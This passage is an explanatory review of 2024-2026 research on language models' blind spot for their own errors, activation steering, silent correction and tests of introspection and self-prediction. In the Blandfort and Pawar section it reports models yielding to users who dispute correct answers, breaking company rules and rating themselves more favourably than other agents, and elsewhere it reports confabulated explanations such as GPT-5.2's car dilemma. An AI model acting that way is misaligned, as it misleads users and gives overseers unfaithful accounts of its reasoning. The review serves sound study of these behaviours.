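He tested 14 non-reasoning models, which answer without first writing out a long chain of working. Their average blind spot was 64.5 per cent. Two commercial models from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had smaller blind spots of 52.5 and 41.4 per cent. Four models had an average blind spot of 62.8 per cent on logic puzzles and on keeping track of shuffled objects. Individual models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 per cent of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4 per cent.

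Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also be large when the model rarely corrects anyone's errors. On the hardest problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 18.1 per cent of the time when the error was the user's and 2.0 per cent when it was its own. That is a blind spot of 88.9 per cent, almost as large as on the school problems, although the difference between the two rates is 16 percentage points instead of 63.

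Moving the error from the model's turn to the user's may also matter. A model replying to a user can reach the right answer by solving the problem afresh, without examining the user's solution. When the error is in its own turn, the question already has an answer, and the usual next step is to stop. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the model has to reopen the question in one version and only answer it in the other. Asking the model whether the answer is correct in both versions would make them more alike.

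### What makes a model check

Tsui tried to set off the check directly by adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, without any further training. "But" and "However" had a similar, smaller effect. The table gives the average percentage of right answers for the 14 models.

| Where the error is | Trivial questions | School problems | Harder problems |
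|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Model's turn, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |

The models evidently had most of the knowledge they needed. But people usually write "Wait" before an objection, so the word also suggests that something is wrong. All the planted answers are wrong, so this test doesn't penalize a model if the word makes it abandon right answers too. In signal detection terms, "Wait" may lower the threshold for finding fault without improving the ability to tell errors from correct answers. Testing the same word after correct answers would settle this.

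Tsui traces the missing habit to training. Companies train chat models on example conversations in which the assistant's replies are mostly polished. In five widely used collections, the median reply contained no words such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "However", and 95 per cent of replies contained at most one. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often including false starts and corrections.

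To test this explanation, he trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples that contained such corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0 per cent. More than 98 per cent of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical problems, so it probably learned a general habit of checking. But part of the fall came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors. On the school problems, its success rate rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent for errors in its own turn but dropped from 65.2 to 55.6 per cent for the user's errors. If the rate for the user's errors had stayed at 65.2 per cent, the blind spot would have been 44 per cent instead of the reported 35.

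Reasoning models have a small blind spot, and some have a negative one. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B shows the effect of reasoning on the same weights, because users can switch its reasoning on or off. When the error was in its own turn, it reached the right answer 11.7 per cent of the time with reasoning off and 84.3 per cent with reasoning on.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, from those in which a model goes back to a step although nothing has visibly gone wrong. Non-reasoning models made very few corrections of the second kind, while reasoning models made them regularly. A model that reacts only to visible problems would leave alone an answer such as "3" with nothing after it, because that answer contradicts nothing else on the page.

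Tsui's 64.5 per cent figure describes non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, the newest of which date from May 2025. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for models released in 2026. Outsiders would find it hard to run on many commercial systems, because most do not let users write text into the model's turn.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Tsui also looked for the difference inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He recorded each model's internal activity at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message. He averaged the differences over many problems and calls the result the conversational-role direction. He could then subtract this direction while the model processed an error in its own turn, making its activity more like that for a user's error.

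This made Llama correct more of the errors. On the school problems, the share of errors it corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent, and to 31.4 per cent with a stronger change. Changes of the same size in a random direction left the share below 3 per cent. The direction came from the school problems alone but also worked on the other two sets, except that its effect on Qwen was unclear for the trivial errors, because Qwen already corrected so many of them.

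The experiment shows that the difference in activity helps cause the difference in behaviour, but this does not account for the whole gap, since Llama corrected 65.2 per cent of the user's errors. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activity along this direction, so the word seems to work through a separate mechanism. Tsui concludes that self-correction depends on knowledge, the conversational role of the text and something that prompts the model to reconsider.

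### A mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a theory of why a language model would overlook errors in what it has written. A model writes one token at a time, and in their theory each internal state depends on the one before it, so a disturbance at one step affects the next. They combine the effects of all the steps into one matrix and calculate its spectral radius, ρ, which is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a disturbance each time, in the long run. A disturbance of size 1 shrinks to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51 if ρ is 0.8, and grows to 1.2, then 1.44, then 1.73 if ρ is 1.2.

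Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. In their account, an error that does not fade changes the model's later predictions, so the error no longer looks out of place. An error in the user's message is fixed text and does not spread in this way. They add that a word such as "Wait" will prompt a correction only if κ, the relative size of the disturbance it causes, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For ρ = 0.95, this threshold is 0.05/1.95, or about 0.026. They put κ for "Wait" at about 0.24 and conclude that the word is easily strong enough.

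They report tests on four text models and several systems that generate images or video. The two ordinary models had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64.2 and 61.5 per cent. The two reasoning models had ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 9.8 and 7.4 per cent. These figures fit the theory, but with so few models, any other difference between the reasoning and ordinary models would explain them equally well.

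The theory has more serious problems:

- The explanation of "Wait" assumes ρ = 0.95, but according to the theory a model with ρ below 1 has no blind spot for the word to remove. When ρ is above 1, the required κ is negative, so any word at all should work. Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call the threshold vacuous there.
- Their proof derives that κ must be *below* the threshold and then states the theorem with κ *above* it.
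- Their main results give a blind spot of 64.5 per cent without any remedy and 6.9 per cent with "Wait", supposedly for their four text models. These match Tsui's averages for 14 models, whereas the four models' own blind spots average about 36 per cent.

Most importantly, the theory contrasts errors that a model generates with errors that it receives as text. In Tsui's experiment, the model receives the error as text in both versions, because Tsui wrote it into the model's turn. The theory therefore gives no reason why the two versions should differ. The experiments with training and with the conversational-role direction are much better evidence about the cause.

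### Noticing an error and naming it

A model may deal with an error without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for explicit correction, in which the model names the wrong claim and rejects it. They inserted a false step, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into the model's working as one of its thoughts and let it continue. They kept only the problems on which it failed to correct the step, then asked it to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the false step word for word outside the model's thoughts, as a message from the user, a result from a calculator or an entry in a block labelled "memory".

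The table shows the results for two large models on 30 mathematical problems each. "Named" is the percentage of cases in which the model explicitly rejected the false step, and "right" is the percentage in which its final answer was correct.

| Where the false step appeared | Qwen2.5 72B: named | Qwen2.5 72B: right | Llama 3.3 70B: named | Llama 3.3 70B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's thoughts | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
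| Also in a user's message | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Also as a calculator's result | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Also in a memory block | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

Chen and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and problem type. In ten of them, at least one of the new labels significantly increased explicit correction, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the step could have helped simply by drawing attention to it, so they also repeated it in the same place but kept it among Qwen's thoughts. The share of cases in which Qwen named it rose only from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent.

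The final answers changed much less, and none of the changes in the table is statistically significant. The models usually reached the right answer even when they did not say that anything was wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can check a claim in its own thoughts but has not learned to treat that claim as something it can single out and reject. Telling Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it name the false step less often, 3.3 per cent of the time.

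But a right answer does not prove that the model noticed the error. The researchers had inserted the false step into otherwise sound working, so the model may have ignored it and relied on the rest. In a separate test with a more neutral request, on problems Qwen had originally solved, it adopted a false claim 83 per cent of the time when the claim appeared in its own thoughts, but at most 3.3 per cent of the time when the same claim came from outside. A model that had noticed the error would not have adopted it so often. The request to look for errors therefore seems to matter, and without it the false step does affect the answer.

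This also explains why Chen's conclusion does not apply to Tsui's results. Tsui's models were not asked to check their work and often left the final answer wrong, so they must have failed at more than naming the error. A model may fail to check until someone asks, and then recalculate without naming what was wrong.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found silent correction in reasoning models too. They inserted arithmetic errors into the working of three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. On school problems, the working reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right in 55 to 78 per cent of cases. The models corrected the error openly in fewer than 6 per cent. Tsui scores only the final answer, so he would count silent recoveries as corrections, which may partly explain why he found only a small blind spot in reasoning models.

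The models might have recovered silently by remembering the answers from training, or by ignoring their working and solving the problem again. To test this, Phan and colleagues used new problems, hid the question so that the model had only the faulty working, and made the answer begin "Based on my thinking above". Some silent recoveries remained in each test. They also found a direction in the models' internal activity that distinguished these recoveries from ordinary right answers. Strengthening it made the models better at finding mistakes, which suggests that the recoveries involve some error detection and not just luck.

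Some patients with anosognosia likewise show signs of knowing what they deny in words, which neurologists call implicit awareness. According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, some deny their paralysis but avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. In a 2007 experiment by Nardone and colleagues, described in *Implicit Selective Attention*, patients responded to a target while distracting words appeared. They were slower than healthy people when the words related to paralysis, but not when the words were neutral. In both the patients and the models, behaviour may reflect a fault that their speech does not acknowledge. The parallel is loose, because the patients who take hold of a tray by one side act on their false belief, and words about paralysis may especially affect anyone who has recently heard them in hospital. Asking patients is also a different test from watching what they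 do. In *Anosognosia and self-correction of naming errors in aphasia*, Dean and colleagues found that direct and indirect measures of awareness depended on different abilities, and warned against treating them as equivalent.

### Errors that the models made themselves

Because planted errors are not a sample of the errors a model makes, Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as if a user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them, depending on the model and the set of errors.

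So out of every 100 of its own errors that a model left uncorrected, it would have corrected roughly 4 to 11 if they had appeared in a user's message. Most of the rest are probably errors the model did not know how to correct, as in the earlier example of the person who cannot mark her own wrong answers. Tsui calls his figure a lower bound on the errors the models had the knowledge to catch.

Even this small effect may not be entirely due to the change of label. Tsui selected errors that the model had failed to correct, so its success rate in its own turn was zero by definition. Seeing the problem again in a user's message gave it a second attempt, which sometimes succeeds by chance. A fair comparison would also give the model a second attempt with the error still in its own turn.

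Phan and colleagues report a similar result for reasoning models that made their own errors. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model reached the right answer after wrong working in 1.9 per cent of all cases on school problems, and the rate was below 1 per cent for every other combination of model and problem set. These percentages understate how often models recovered, because most of the working was right. When the working was wrong, the models reached the right answer in between zero and about 11 per cent of cases, far below the figures for planted errors.

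A model's own errors may be harder for it to correct because the reasoning that produced them still looks right to it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models, without outside help, corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger model did. It suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, while weaker models make shallow ones that are easy to fix. If so, the gap measured with planted errors will overstate the blind spot most for strong models, because an obvious slip such as 1 + 1 = 3 is unlike the errors they usually make.

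### Whether the label amounts to a self

Tsui planted the errors in his main experiment, so they were the model's "own" only by their place and label. When he changed Llama's internal activity most strongly, it sometimes wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if its own text were a user's message. The model seems to have treated the text according to the role the text appeared to have.

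The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that even "own" and "other" may be the wrong division. Qwen named the false step 70.0 per cent of the time when it appeared in a block labelled "memory", but only 30.0 per cent when the researchers replaced that word with a meaningless string. Putting the step in plain brackets, with no change of role, gave 33.3 per cent. If the model had only sorted text into its own and other people's, the meaningless label should have worked as well as "memory". The "memory" label also doesn't clearly mark text as someone else's, since an agent's memory is often a record of its own earlier work.

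Chen and colleagues think that models learn to answer and dispute certain kinds of text, and that the label that works best is the one under which a claim of that kind would normally appear. Labeling a claim as memory worked best on most of the math problems, and labeling it as a user's message worked best on logic puzzles. On this view, a model doesn't challenge its own thoughts because its training seldom presented them as something to respond to. They call the "self" that fails to correct itself a product of the chat format.

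Telling a model who wrote a text can also affect how it judges the text, but the evidence conflicts. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that a model's rating of a piece of work shifts with the turn in which the work appears, but hardly changes when the model is simply told who wrote it. Kumaran, however, found that Gemma stopped favouring its visible answer when told that another model had given it.

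To have a self in a fuller sense here, a model would have to treat a text differently because it had produced it, regardless of where the text appeared or how it was labeled. Planted errors cannot test for this. They show that the same model can judge a claim well under one label and leave it unexamined under another.

Carruthers's theory allows the same in people, since he thinks we interpret our own words and other people's with one system, which seldom rechecks our own. The chat models show that such an arrangement is possible, although in them it comes largely from training examples, and a few thousand more examples can weaken it. Their blind spot is not evidence of privileged access either, because the label that triggers it is in the input, and anyone who sees the whole conversation can read it.

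## Whether a model knows things about itself that an observer cannot

Researchers have tested directly whether a model has privileged access to its own states, which the blind spot in error correction does not show. Most of their tests check whether a model can predict something about itself better than another model can from the same evidence.

### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

Felix Binder and colleagues introduced the standard design in 2024. To test a model, A, a researcher

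1. records how A responds to many prompts;
2. trains A on part of the record to predict its own responses;
3. trains another model, B, on the same part of the record to predict A's responses;
4. asks both models about prompts from the rest of the record and compares their accuracy.

Model B can learn whatever the record of model A's behavior reveals about A. If A still predicts itself better than B does, it must be using something the record does not contain. Binder and colleagues found that A predicted itself better, but mainly on simple tasks, and the advantage did not reliably extend to tasks unlike those in training.

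The researcher also has to test how well both models predict B, because A may simply be the more capable model. Suppose A predicts itself correctly 75 per cent of the time and B predicts A correctly 70 per cent of the time. If A also predicts B correctly 70 per cent of the time and B predicts itself correctly only 65 per cent of the time, A is five points better whichever model they are predicting. Its lead in predicting itself would then show that it is the better predictor, not that it has access to itself.

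Even if each model predicts itself better than the other does, this does not show how it gets its answer. If A is asked whether it would prefer a small reward now or a larger one later, it will probably consider the choice and report the result. The same weights produce the report and the behaviour, so the two will tend to agree. B cannot work out A's answer this way because its weights are different. A would then have a way to find the answer that only it can use, without observing any of its internal states. This is closer to the transparency view, on which people find out what they think by considering the question itself, than to the idea of an inner sense.

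### Knowing which questions it can answer

A model might have privileged access to what it knows. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right. When the models could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. But Qwen also answered more of such questions correctly (83.5 per cent, against 78.3 per cent for Llama), and a model that knows the right answer can use it to judge any model's answer. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge.

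Xiao and colleagues therefore hid the answers and asked each model to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would get it right. The difference almost disappeared. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6 per cent of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2 per cent of the time. They conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness. But always predicting that Llama would succeed would also give about 78 per cent accuracy. By this measure, neither model had learned to identify the questions Llama would get wrong, so their similar scores are weak evidence that Llama had no private information.

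In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it read questions, and trained a probe to predict from that activity whether Llama would answer each one correctly. They also trained probes to predict Llama's success from the activity of other models reading the same questions. They then repeated the experiment, predicting the success of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

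On the full sets of questions, a model's own activity was hardly better than another model's at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose an observer model predicts that Llama will be right on exactly the questions the observer itself would get right. If the two are both right or both wrong on 80 per cent of questions, the observer will predict Llama's result correctly on all of those without knowing anything about Llama, and incorrectly on the other 20 per cent.

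So the researchers scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now gave the better prediction for all three models and all three sets of questions. On school and competition mathematics, it gave no advantage, and on one of the two sets, other models' activity usually gave the better prediction.

The advantage on factual questions was small. In a rerun that added a larger model to the comparison, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 on a scale that measures how often a probe ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. An advantage of 0.02 means that the probe ranks two more such pairs correctly in every hundred. The advantage was absent in the models' early layers and grew towards the later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving a particular fact. Models retain different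 facts from training, and an observer cannot tell from the question which facts a model has retained. The difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on the problem itself, which any model can read.

The choice of questions favours the model's own activity, because it leaves only those on which the observer's own success is a misleading guide. That is a fair way to find out whether private information exists, but it exaggerates how useful the information would be, since the advantage nearly vanishes on the full sets. Also, probes made the predictions, not the models themselves. Llama's activity may show that it is about to get a question wrong even if Llama cannot report this. Researchers could test whether it can by training Llama and Qwen to predict Llama's success, as Binder did, and comparing them on the questions that only one of them answers correctly.

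### Predicting its own behaviour

A model might also know its dispositions, such as what it would do if a user pressed it to abandon a correct answer. The most favourable evidence comes from models' explanations of their own answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explain their answers. Another model, the predictor, then guessed each model's answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it.

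Mayne and colleagues scored an explanation by the share of the predictor's errors it removed. If the predictor was right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation removed 9 of the 30 errors in every hundred guesses, or 30 per cent. The models' explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of errors. When the researchers substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family of models. If predictors are right about 70 per cent of the time without help, as the reported gains suggest, a model's own explanation leads to roughly one more correct guess in a hundred than the substitute does.

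Mayne and colleagues found that models explained themselves better than outsiders did, and they attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge. Some of the difference could come from the reasoning many of the models write out before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, also did better than outsiders.

However, each outsider had explained only its own answer, which happened to match the other model's, and had no record of that model's behaviour. Suppose Claude judges heart disease mostly by age and Gemini mostly by chest pain, and both decide that a patient is ill. Claude will probably mention age and Gemini chest pain, so each explanation will be a better guide to the model that wrote it, even if neither model inspected its own reasoning. An outsider that had studied a hundred of Claude's diagnoses might explain them as well as Claude does.

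Some explanations also resembled the confabulated reasons that people give. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would let a car kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It did nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Among the ten models for which Mayne and colleagues give the figure, between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong guess.

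In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closer to giving both models the same evidence. They searched many conversations for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour.

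Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on 23,944 questions, once about itself and once about the other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better.

With the same pair of models, Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction on a narrower question, whether a model would change its answer if the researcher removed a hint from the prompt. Binder and colleagues had found no advantage on questions about hints, though with different models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may have to learn the general pattern of its behaviour before it can use any private signal, and more varied behaviour would take more training data to learn. This explanation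 could be used to explain away almost any negative result, but researchers could test it by checking whether the advantage appears as the training set grows.

Training can also make a model's self-predictions out of date by changing the behaviour the model has to predict. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent this in Qwen by penalising changes in its ordinary replies during training. Its behaviour hardly changed, but its predictions did not improve, so changes in behaviour probably don't explain why self-prediction had no advantage.

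In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about themselves, mostly without training them to answer. Using nine standard tests, they measured how often twelve models from six companies did things like give in to a user who disputed a correct answer or break a company's rules. They then asked each model to predict how often it would do so under various conditions, such as when the disputed answer was about law or about chemistry. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

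| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answers about itself, after it saw the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about "capable AI agents in general", after it saw the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

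The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that the models did worse when the question left them out. The 0.35 for the other models is slightly inflated, because an average of several answers is usually more accurate than any one of them. A comparison without averaging gave nearly the same result. A model's answers about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not know themselves detectably better than smaller models did.

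If all models behaved alike, a model would have nothing specific to itself to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each test was specific to the model. The share was only about 4 per cent on a test of ability, because the models found the same subjects hard. It was as much as 97 per cent on tests in which an agent had to follow a company's policy, but there the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, which makes prediction difficult for anyone. A test of demographic bias is more informative because the models differed a great deal and saw everything that defined each condition. Their predictions about themselves and about AI agents in general were equally good, with a correlation of 0.26 for both.

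The models' self-predictions contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for that behaviour, the self-predictions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what the models did. This may be self-knowledge, or the self-predictions may reflect something in the questions that the other models' average behaviour does not capture.

Models did not benefit more than an outsider from seeing records of their own past behaviour. When models saw how they had behaved under other conditions, their predictions reached a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records. This third-person advantage may exist because Claude Sonnet 4 is better at reading records than some of the models it judged.

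Like the people in Pronin and Kugler's experiments, the models rated themselves more favourably than others. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they gave rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general when they had only a description of the test, and 9 points lower when they had seen the questions. On the test of ability, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating on new data.

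### Reporting its present state

The theories of self-knowledge are mainly about passing thoughts, and the nearest thing in a model is its internal state while it is answering. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan tested whether a model could report its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. They asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection in a minimal sense if the temperature had helped cause it.

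*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* proposes a stricter standard. To introspect, a model must obtain information about itself more reliably than an outsider could by any method that takes no more computation. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged their own sampling temperature. They nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting, so they were apparently going by the style of the sentence. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were, and none of them did better than chance.

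That rules out one supposed example of introspection, but temperature is a poor test of whether a model has access to what happens inside it. The model computes probabilities for the possible next words, and the software running it applies the temperature afterwards, when it picks one. Even perfect access to the network's internal activity would therefore not directly reveal the temperature.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, devised a more direct test that changes a model's internal activity. The experimenter records the model's activity as it processes a concept, such as bread, and subtracts its activity on neutral text to get a list of numbers, *v*, that represents the concept. While the model answers a question, the experimenter changes its activity *h* at one layer to *h* + α*v*, where α is a chosen strength. In the prompt, the experimenter tells the model that a "thought"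 may be injected on half of the trials, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Nothing in the text shows whether the experimenter has injected one.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of trials and Llama in up to 32 per cent, depending on the layer. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, though the researchers ran only 30 such trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. Even at the best layer, Qwen named the injected concept in only 14 per cent of trials and Llama in 13 per cent.

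Their wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Three-quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's commonest wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something unusual has happened but mostly can't tell what it is. Three further results support this:

- The researchers put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, so that it seemed to have said "Bread" for no reason. This helped the models to name the concept much more than to detect the injection.
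- When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, Qwen detected it about as often, but at many layers mentioned the concept far less.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Its correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words, depending on the layer.

The correct names therefore seem to come largely from the injection, which makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. If so, the injection pushes the model towards saying "bread", and the model may not have recognised a thought about bread.

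The claim that the models detect injections depends on ruling out a tendency to say yes. Injection rarely made the models say yes to simple factual questions whose answer was no. But with a prompt closer to that of the main experiment, Qwen said in 29 per cent of trials at one setting that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes explains only some of its reports.

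Lederman and Mahowald also ran a third-person control. The model read a conversation in which an experimenter told another model about injected thoughts, and was asked whether that other model had received one. The researchers were altering the activity of the model doing the reading, which had no evidence about the other. At many layers, it answered yes about the other model as often as about itself. At some early layers, it answered yes much more often about itself, and in an earlier version of the paper Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state.

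They have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The third-person prompt was much longer than the first-person one, and when they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, its reports at the early layers also fell. Prompt length had apparently produced most of the difference. They then wrote a short third-person prompt that asked Qwen about a second participant called "Chat". Qwen said yes about Chat far more often than it had with the long prompt, but often still less than about itself. They think the remaining gap supports direct access, though less firmly than they had claimed, because the results are so sensitive to wording and the prompt used an unfamiliar role.

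### Where inference fits

If Carruthers's ISA theory applied to a chat model, the model would know itself only by reading the conversation and applying what it has learned about AI systems. An equally able observer with the same text should then predict the model as well as the model predicts itself.

The results on dispositions mostly fit this. Karvonen's models did no better on themselves than on each other, and the models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests answered questions about themselves much as they answered questions about AI agents in general. The models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests did rate themselves more favourably, but the evidence was the same for both questions, so something besides inference would have to explain the difference, such as training that discourages a model from admitting to harmful behaviour.

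But the dispute between Carruthers and his opponents is not about dispositions, since his theory does not cover knowledge of one's own character. Nichols and Stich could accept every result on dispositions and still believe in a mechanism that detects one's own passing thoughts.

Ashuach's signal on factual questions fits less well, since it is in the model's activity and not in the question. If a model can use the signal, it has a source of self-knowledge besides reading the text. Carruthers could compare the signal to feeling that you know a country's capital before the name comes to mind. On his theory, that feeling would be private evidence that a person still has to interpret. The experiments do not show whether a model has anything like that, because they used only probes to read the signal.

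In concept injection experiments, naming the injected thought looks like inference, because a model does better when the word appears in one of its earlier replies or when the injection keeps pushing it towards the word. But detecting the injection does not look like inference from the model's own words. Qwen often gave its verdict in the first word of its reply, and an out-of-place "Bread" in its earlier turn never led it to report an injection that had not happened.

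Detection does not support the self-monitoring account much either. The mechanism that Nichols and Stich describe has to pass on what a belief is about, and the signal in these models seems to carry little or no such information. Injection is also not a normal event for a model, so noticing it does not show that a model can notice its ordinary thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up a plausible account of what it was.
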